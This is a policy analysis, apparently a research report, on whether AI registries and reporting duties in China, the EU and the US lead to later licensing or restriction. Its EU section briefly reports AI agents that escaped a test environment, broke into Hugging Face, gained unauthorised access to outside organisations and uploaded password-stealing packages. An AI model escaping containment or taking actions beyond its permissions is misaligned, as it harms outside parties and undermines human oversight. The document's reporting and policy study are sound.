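On paper, the filing was at level 1, though the same rules added duties of conduct. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI law, lists several. Companies with influence over public opinion must carry out a security assessment. Every provider must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and none may use people's shopping habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. In January 2023 a second set of rules extended filing to "deep synthesis" (generated text, voices, music and images) and to companies that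 supply the technology to others.

### From filing to approval

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the CAC published draft rules for generative AI the following April. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. It requires providers whose services could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and to file their algorithm under the 2022 procedure. Officials have built a separate review of the model on these two duties. It works roughly like this:

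1. The company tests its model and writes a safety report.
2. It sends the report to the provincial cyberspace office, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office checks the documents and tries out the model, and may send the company away to make changes.
4. The CAC in Beijing carries out its own review and, if satisfied, adds the service to the national list.
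5. The company opens the service to the public.

A national standards committee, TC260, published detailed criteria in February 2024. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". When testers sample 1,000 of these questions, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

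Officials do withhold approval. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou who said that the company had failed its first review without being given a clear reason, had asked other companies what to change, and had passed on its second attempt after months of work. By the definitions used here this is level 3, even if the Chinese government calls it a filing. The government has a legal reason to use that term. A ministry can require a filing, but China's Administrative Licensing Law of 2003 doesn't let it create a new licence through its own rules.

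China had listed 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local offices had also registered 435 applications that run on a model already on the list, which is a lighter procedure. The CAC added 48 services and 46 applications in January and February 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records, and a further notice from Digital Policy Alert gives 72 and 49 for March and April. Assuming that the CAC removed none, the totals at the end of April 2026 were:

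services: 748 + 48 + 72 = 868

applications: 435 + 46 + 49 = 530

These totals show that the review is not a de facto ban, but they don't show how strict it is, because the CAC doesn't publish the number of services it has rejected. Some officials also want the lists to grow. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presents the city's 200 or more registered models as an industrial achievement.

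### Did a light registry harden?

Registration in China did become licensing, as Loesel says, but he gets the timing wrong. The 2022 rule that let companies file after launch was for recommendation algorithms. Large companies were never free to launch a generative AI chatbot and tell the government later. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but limited it to invited users. It opened the bot to everyone on 31 August, about two weeks after the Measures took effect and on the same day as several rivals that had also just received approval.

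The other explanation is that the government wanted to control content from the beginning and used the registry to do it. The filing criterion supports this, because it is based on whether a service could sway public opinion, whereas European and American lawmakers look at how much computation went into a model. The CAC and the police ministry had already used the same wording about public opinion in a 2018 rule on security assessments for online services, more than three years before the algorithm registry opened.

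Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), dates official concern about recommendation algorithms to 2017, when the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, attacked the app Toutiao for letting a program choose people's news. He also describes how the rules gained other aims. Public anger about the treatment of delivery drivers, for example, led to a clause on how algorithms assign their work. The registry's original aim was therefore content control, but it had others by the time it opened.

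The history of the 2023 Measures complicates both explanations, because the final text was softer than the draft.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must file | Anyone offering generative AI to the public | Only services that could influence public opinion |
| When | Before offering the service | No time stated |
| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy |
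| Training data | Providers guarantee that it is truthful and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the model, with no deadline |
| Research | No clear exemption | Exempt if the public in China can't use the service |

A government intent on tightening control step by step would not normally loosen its own draft rules within three months. Most of the concessions made them easier to follow, but the ban on politically forbidden content remained. This fits a government that wanted both censorship and a competitive AI industry.

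One row of the table supports Loesel. The final text dropped the requirement that companies file before offering a service, but officials went on to require approval first. The filing duty therefore became a licence in practice without any new law, as happened to American doctors under the Harrison Act. Officials could do this because the Measures didn't define a satisfactory security assessment, and a company that needs the regulator's goodwill is unlikely to sue over a refusal.

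It is much less clear that the 2022 registry caused the 2023 approvals. The registry gave the CAC an online filing system, a procedure to refer to and staff who had read other companies' self-assessments, which may explain how the CAC drafted rules less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. But China already required prior approval for other media without any such registry. Since 2016 a company has needed approval for each mobile game it publishes, and in 2018 the government stopped approving games for about nine months. The government would very probably have reviewed chatbots too, even without the 2022 registry.

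The Chinese case shows that officials can use a registration procedure to refuse entries when the rules are vague and nobody can effectively challenge them. It provides little evidence on whether a registry changes the views of voters or legislators, since neither had much influence on the outcome.

### Labels, companions and a clean-up campaign

China has added several duties since 2023. One, in force since September 2025, requires providers to label AI-generated content with a visible mark and another in the file's metadata. Under the labelling rules, companies must also include material about their labels when they file an algorithm or submit a security assessment. Officials could therefore use an existing procedure to check compliance. This is the best evidence from China that a registry makes further rules easier to add, although labelling is a duty rather than a restriction.

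Rules on human-like AI services, such as artificial companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft from December 2025 would have required providers to remind users every two hours to take a break, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. These requirements address emotional dependence, which has little to do with the contents of the registry and also worries legislators in countries without one.

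The registry also helps with enforcement. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the first stage of a CAC campaign against AI misuse dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content. A similar campaign in 2025 named offering generative AI without filing as its first target. Once a list of approved services exists, officials can prove an offence by showing that an app isn't on it, without having to show that the app did any harm. The same newsletter reports that China's planning agency wants to speed up work on a general AI law, which might give the approval system a stronger legal basis or replace it.

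### What companies tell the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which legislators adopted in June 2024, contains two registration duties. The first covers general-purpose models. If a developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train one, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model poses no such risk despite its size, but the Commission can reject the argument. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU can also designate smaller models.

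Officials can't refuse a notification, so the duty to notify is at level 1. The systemic-risk classification adds level 2 duties to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Developers can't escape these duties by failing to notify, because the duties depend on the classification. If legislators deleted the notification duty, the Commission would keep all its powers over large models, though it might take longer to find out about some of them.

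The second duty covers AI systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit and education, which the Act calls high-risk. Before selling one, a provider must enter itself and the system in an EU database, much of which will be public. The provider must also register if it considers its system in one of these areas harmless, perhaps because it only sorts documents.

### One law with several starting dates

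The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, when companies had already been notifying it for a year. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The starting dates alone show a registry in 2025 followed by the power to withdraw models in 2026.

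| Starts to apply | Rule | When legislators adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, such as social scoring | 2024 |
| 2 August 2025 | Notification and duties of conduct for large models | 2024 |
| 2 August 2026 | Powers to evaluate, restrict and fine | 2024 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without consent | 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in sensitive areas | 2024, postponed in 2026 |
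| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products such as lifts and toys | 2024, postponed in 2026 |

The same vote created the notification duty and the Commission's powers. Companies could object to these powers before June 2024, and many did. Legislators gave companies a year to prepare before the Commission could punish them. A fine in 2027 would therefore apply the law as written, and would not be evidence that registration had led to harsher restrictions. REACH, the EU's chemicals law, has the same structure.

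### What the Omnibus changed

Legislators have amended the AI Act once, through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk systems would have begun. It postponed those duties by 16 months for systems in sensitive areas and by a year for systems in products, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. The new dates do not depend on when the standards arrive, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

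The postponement also means that, in practice, providers don't have to register anything in the database until December 2027, when the rules that determine which systems are high-risk begin to apply.

The Commission originally proposed to abolish registration for systems that providers judge to be harmless, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement, calling it crucial for supervision and public accountability, but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider the system harmless or list the countries where they sell it. They must still keep their full assessment and show it to the authorities on request.

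When European legislators first revised an AI registration duty, they made it slightly lighter. This is only modest evidence against the fear that registration leads to later restrictions, because the database had not yet revealed anything alarming and the legislators were responding to complaints about paperwork.

The same package includes a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. Nobody in the EU may sell or use an AI system to create realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, or to create child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and the provider hasn't taken adequate measures to prevent it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

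The EU would almost certainly have banned "nudification" apps without a registry. The Omnibus justifies the ban by the apps' widespread use, which people had learned about from victims and the news. Most of these apps have never been on any EU list, and the ban came a year before the database of high-risk systems was due to start working. The ban could be counted as following registration by 16 months, because developers have had to notify the EU of large models since August 2025, but those notices are about training compute and systemic risk.

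The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises large models, a larger role in supervising products built on those models. The European Parliament and Council say this is meant to keep two authorities from examining the same company. The change shifts power from national authorities to the Commission but does not introduce a permit requirement.

### The first questions to AI companies

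The AI Office started with formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first to 24 August 2026, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates it to 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Companies can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

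The AI Office probably relied little on the notification list to choose recipients, because the makers of the most advanced models are well known. Developers of smaller general-purpose models don't have to notify the Commission, so the AI Office must have found many of the 30 companies in other ways.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 mattered more. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating both companies and had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent them more specific questions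 on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said it could open formal investigations.

By early December the Commission had not announced a fine for any developer of a general-purpose model or ordered a model off the market. It may lack the staff to move quickly. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the pace and funding of enforcement.

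### Where European rules could still tighten

European rules could become stricter through interpretation, as the Harrison Act did. Virkkunen told journalists that the EU AI Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, but CSIS writes that the text of the Act does not require this. The requirement comes from a code of practice, which companies may sign as one way to show compliance. If the AI Office began treating outside testing as compulsory for all these developers, it would add a duty without a vote, though this would still be level 2.

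The Act's rules on incident reporting are similarly vague. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. A computer break-in that causes no physical damage might not count. The Commission's guidelines say that serious cybersecurity breaches do count, but the guidelines aren't binding. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a library of shared software. Some of those packages tried to steal users' passwords.

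There is also a dispute about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers companies that put models on the European market, wherever they are based. But it exempts research and testing before release, and some lawyers quoted by Constantin think this puts the escapes outside the AI Office's authority. LawAI considers the Hugging Face case easier to bring under the Act than most, because one of the models involved went on public sale during the incident.

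If the AI Office loses that argument, its reporting duty will have missed the incidents that frightened people most, and legislators may want to replace it with something stronger. This would be Volokh's mechanism, in which a weak first rule creates demand for a harsher one. An early sign of such demand came in September, when Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups have so far asked only that EU leaders back full enforcement of the existing law.

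If the EU adopts a licence or a cap, the incidents will be an obvious common cause. To show that the reporting duty contributed, a researcher would need evidence that its gaps changed somebody's vote, for example that a legislator who opposed licensing in 2024 later supported it because companies had failed to report.

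## What has followed AI reporting and registration in the United States?

President Biden ordered AI developers to report their largest training runs in October 2023, 21 months before the EU's notification duty began. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The federal government took its harshest action against AI models in June 2026, when it had no reporting duty or registry of its own. New York has since opened a registry, but it is too new for its effects to be known.

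### Reports, then an export licence, then neither

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to describe the training, say who held the weights and how they protected them, and hand over safety test results. Officials gained no power to stop a training run, so the reporting requirement was level 1.

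Owners of large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful. The order covered clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, which would reach the training threshold in under two weeks:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

At 40 per cent of the theoretical speed, which is more realistic, it would take about a month.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. Companies would report every quarter on any such training or cluster they had started or planned for the next six months, and would have 30 days to answer follow-up questions. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. It never issued a final version.

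The same bureau runs export controls, and in January 2025 it reused the 10^26 threshold in a licensing rule. A company would need a licence to send the weights of an unpublished model above the threshold abroad, unless the recipient was headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allied countries. That is level 3 for exports, although a developer could still train the model and sell access to it without permission.

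The best federal evidence that reporting leads to restriction is that the office that had proposed the reports wrote the licensing rule four months later and used the same threshold. Developers who had accepted 10^26 operations as the threshold for reporting now needed permission at that level too. The reporting order had already defined a large model and gotten the industry used to the definition, so the rule's drafters didn't have to.

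It is weaker evidence that the reporting duty caused the licence. The bureau had restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, a year before Biden's order, and most of the January 2025 rule was about chips. The chip restrictions left an obvious gap, because a foreign company that couldn't buy the chips might still obtain the weights of a model that someone else had trained on them. Without the order, the drafters would have had to choose their own compute threshold, but that would probably not have stopped them from requiring a licence.

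Trump revoked the reporting order on 20 January 2025. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying with the export rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Federal policy went from level 0 to level 1, then to level 3 for exports, and back to level 0 in less than 19 months.

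These repeals count against the claim that reporting duties lead to restrictions. If a reporting duty builds lasting pressure for control, through staff who want more power or voters who get used to oversight, some of that pressure should have survived a change of president. Both rules might have survived if the election had gone differently, but that would mean the election mattered more than the reporting duty.

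### One number, several levels

Lawmakers have kept using the threshold since both rules ended. Two state laws use it, and Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes its use in a Utah bill and in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress.

| Rule or bill | What applies above 10^26 operations | Highest level | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Reports to the Commerce Department | 1 | Trump revoked it in 2025 |
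| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plans and audits | 2 | The governor vetoed it |
| Export rule, 2025 | A licence to send weights abroad | 3 | The Commerce Department dropped it in 2025 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Safety plans and incident reports | 2 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Registration, safety plans and incident reports | 2 | In force from January 2027 |
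| Utah's HB 286, 2026 | Safety plans and incident reports | 2 | Died in the state senate |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Audits, incident reports and emergency suspension | 4 | In committee |

Some of these also have a revenue or cost condition. Only two of the seven attach a restriction to the threshold, and one of those is a bill. Legislators seem to decide how strict they want to be and then borrow the threshold everyone else uses, so the copying in January 2025 is weaker evidence than it first looks.

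The Utah bill also shows that even reporting requirements can meet strong resistance. It cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but in February 2026 the White House wrote to a Republican leader in the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which went no further.

### The June 2026 export controls

The White House review that alarmed Loesel and Castro in May 2026 became an executive order on government access to models before release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft gave the government access to a model for up to 90 days, and that some industry officials wanted 14. On 2 June, Trump signed a version that allowed up to 30 days.

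Under the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability rather than a compute threshold. Developers take part voluntarily, and Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), read this clause as confirming the administration's commitment to a voluntary approach.

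Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

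On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the rule on Mythos. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The requirement was legally level 3, because Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but its effect on customers was closer to that of a temporary ban.

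Officials had to interpret the law broadly to impose these controls. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Lutnick relied partly on a power to tell a single company that it needs a licence when foreign military intelligence services might obtain its product. The Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, only its weights or source code. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

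Officials interpreted old export laws to cover something new, as had happened with the Harrison Act. But the export laws already let them require licences, so they didn't have to turn a registry into a licensing system.

### Where the government's information came from

The letter cited the danger that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. The immediate trigger seems to have been a tip. Mayer Brown cites public reports that an American company had contacted senior officials after researchers found a way around the models' safeguards.

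Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It said the government had described the method only verbally, that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without any trick. The government has not published its account, so outsiders have mostly heard Anthropic's side.

No AI registry appears to have supplied any of this information. Officials knew to write to Anthropic because it was selling Fable to the public. They knew something about Fable's safeguards because Anthropic had let the government test them in the weeks before launch. Trump had revoked the federal reporting duty almost 17 months earlier, and New York would not open its registry for another five months. California had been collecting incident reports since January, but public accounts of the decision don't mention them.

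The episode therefore counts as a restriction without a registry, and officials had no trouble finding the company they wanted to restrict.

A registry might have led to a milder response. If officials had held comparable test results for the leading models, they could have checked Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5 before sending the letter. But they had already helped test Fable and still acted abruptly, so more information might not have restrained them.

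Information from the developer played a larger part in the next case. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and said it had shown the government the model's capabilities and its release plans in advance. It said that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners, and that it had told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

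This case is much closer to what critics of registries fear, because a company told the government about a model and the government asked it to hold the model back. Castro had worried about this use of voluntary access. However, OpenAI wasn't obeying a reporting law, and it had just watched Anthropic lose two products overnight. If OpenAI had said nothing, officials would have learned about GPT-5.6 on launch day and could have sent a second letter. The preview probably affected the timing and politeness of the government's intervention more than its ability to intervene.

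### Is it a licence?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has built a licensing system without asking Congress. It says the government now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them. In early August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but did not publish it. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. Its main objection is that a president could use a secret process to punish a critic or favour a friend.

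The administration can answer that no law requires developers to take part and that the June order expressly disclaims licensing. The controls on Anthropic applied to one company and lasted less than three weeks. OpenAI described its limited release as a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. The order and the letter also do not strictly contradict each other legally, since section 3(c) limits only what the order itself authorises, and Lutnick relied on a different law.

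For those 18 days Anthropic needed the government's approval, and the government could have refused. OpenAI had no formal duty to wait for approval, but it waited, and the threat was recent enough that its consent is hard to call free. So what happened in June seems to have been licensing in effect. It is harder to say whether the framework still works that way, because outsiders can't read it. If a developer released a very capable model without first showing it to the government and faced no consequences, the framework would be as voluntary as the White House says.

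Informal controls can create demand for formal ones. Anthropic responded to Lutnick's letter by repeating that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security notes that private letters like this one have often come before broader public export restrictions. If Congress passes a licensing law in the next few years, the events of June 2026 will more plausibly help explain it than the reports Biden asked for.

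### New York's registry

New York's legislature passed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version prohibited companies from releasing unsafe models (Edwards, 2026, *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*) and required a yearly independent audit (Mondaq, *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a law closer to California's, and she signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*).

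The amendments removed the prohibition and the audit and added the registry. This fits the idea that registration can replace restriction, although Hochul's wish to match California would explain the weaker rules just as well.

Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to register. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its main owners (for a private company, anyone with 5 per cent or more). The section does not list any information about the models themselves among the statement's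 contents.

A company must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change or it transfers ownership of the model. The regulator is DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must publish a list of the companies that have filed.

The rule that nobody may operate without filing sounds like a licence, but the section gives DIGIT no power to refuse or cancel a statement. If a company doesn't file, DIGIT can fine it $1,000 a day after a hearing:

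$1,000 × 365 = $365,000 a year

That is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of even the smallest company the law covers. The prohibition could matter more than the fine, because New York's attorney general can ask a court to stop a business that persistently breaks the law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the law would be enforced against unregistered companies.

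The duty could still grow without a new vote by the legislature. Statements must contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could lengthen the form and perhaps treat an incomplete statement as no filing at all. Section 1429 also lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. But these changes would remain at level 1 as long as DIGIT only asked for information, and neither section provides for approval of a model before its release.

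From January 2028, DIGIT must also send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the Act. It could use these reports to ask for more power, and they will show whether it seeks the power to refuse an entry.

The rest of the Act is at level 2. Large developers must publish and follow a safety plan, and every three months they must send DIGIT a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These duties passed in the same statute as the registry, so the registry can't have led to them.

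The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to register. The day the portal opened, Hochul launched a state research centre at Binghamton University to test advanced models, although Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. A week later, the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review.

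### A kill switch before the first registration

At a press conference on September 21, Hochul was already talking about stricter rules, saying that the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their own models would be level 2, while letting the state order a shutdown would be a restriction.

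Edwards calls this a significant about-face for a governor who had weakened the same law a year earlier. No filing can have changed her mind, because the portal would not open for another seven weeks. Her reversal instead followed news of the summer's break-ins by AI agents and of a call for a slowdown from executives of several AI companies earlier that month.

The RAISE Act as a whole may still have helped Hochul's proposal. She presented the proposal as a way to build on the Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. When she signed the Act in December 2025, its sponsor Alex Bores said that it "sets the stage for greater disclosure, learning, and legislative action", according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. This is good evidence that Bores saw the Act as a step toward further legislation, but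 it doesn't show that legislators who wouldn't otherwise support a kill switch will now vote for one.

California offers a rough comparison because it regulates large AI developers without making them register. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Governor Gavin Newsom has also proposed kill switches, and Edwards describes Hochul as following California's lead. Both governors proposed the same measure after the same scare, though only New York had passed a registration law. This suggests that registration made little difference, but the comparison can't rule out an effect from reporting, because both states require it.

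Illinois has gone further than California or New York in regulating companies' conduct. Its SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has requirements similar to California's and adds independent audits of whether companies comply with their safety commitments. If New York adopts audits in 2028, Illinois's example would be a reason to doubt that New York's registry led to them. Another would be that New York's legislators had voted for audits before they created the registry.

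A loose count could also include New York's one-year moratorium on building large data centres, a level 4 measure that Hochul ordered in July 2026, seven months after she signed the RAISE Act. But the moratorium concerns buildings, and it came before anyone had registered. Voters elsewhere approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), so an AI registry is not necessary for this kind of restriction.

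New York's registry may not last long enough to test whether registration leads to later restrictions. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and several proposals in Congress would override parts of those laws. If the registry stays in force, the comparison of states outlined earlier could begin with its first filings.

### Bills in Congress

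None of the main federal proposals for reviewing or stopping frontier models had become law by the beginning of December 2026. Some are formal bills, while others are outlines or private drafts.

| Proposal | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Outside verifiers assess the largest developers, and the Commerce Secretary may suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees since 23 July |
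| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies keep the ability to shut down their systems, and the Homeland Security Secretary may order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Sponsors announced it in July |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bars the release of superintelligence and pauses advanced development until a new federal agency exists | Sponsors introduced it in both chambers in September |
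| Senate duty-of-care draft | The Commerce Secretary may demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and the government may block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September |
| Senator Warner's SAFE AI Act | A federal standards agency leads a process to test and verify models | Part of a framework published in July |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | Independent audits before release, under enforceable federal standards | Outline |
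| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department may ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses a near-term catastrophic risk | Private draft |

The first three descriptions and Warner's come mainly from Crowell & Moring. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) made the Senate draft public, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would override state AI laws. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the company's draft, which would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic's experience in June gave it reason to want a judge involved.

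The FRONTIER Act comes closest to linking information directly to restriction. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the government would license the outside verifiers, who could see a developer's confidential records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then issue an emergency order. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the bill would also require developers to register.

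If Congress passed it in that form, the first suspension of a model would follow registration and might well rely on information collected under the law. But Congress would have approved the power to suspend in the same vote as the reporting duties, as the EU did with the AI Act. A better test would come if Congress enacted only the reporting duties and added the emergency power a few years later, citing what the reports contained.

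Bills that don't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the next one after winning them in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Her new version would leave stricter state laws in place and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Measures on chip exports have a better chance of passing this winter, as part of the annual defence bill.

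Democratic control makes new duties more likely, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56. Democrats also disagree about how strict to be. According to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, their ideas range from federal technical standards to a charter for AI companies like the one national banks need before they can open.

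## Which kinds of AI registry would make restriction easier?

A registry makes a later restriction easier to enforce only if it contains information officials couldn't easily find elsewhere. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick didn't need a registry to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026, but finding the owners of 10,000 second-hand chips without one would have been much harder.

| What is on the list | What officials can usually learn without it | What the list would let them do |
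|---|---|---|
| Developers | The names of the largest | Write to lesser-known companies |
| Training runs | Little, until the company announces a model | Intervene before the model exists |
| Models and their weights | Which models are on sale | Order whoever holds a closed model to withdraw it |
| Chips and clusters | Where the largest data centres are | Find smaller clusters and trace resold chips |

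### Developers, training runs and weights

A registry of large developers would help officials least, because there are only a handful and officials already know who they are. New York's registry will hold their addresses, contacts and main owners, which might save officials a little time. A registry that included small companies would be more useful, though a company that meant to break a later rule might not register. Officials could then punish it just for not registering, as Chinese regulators can.

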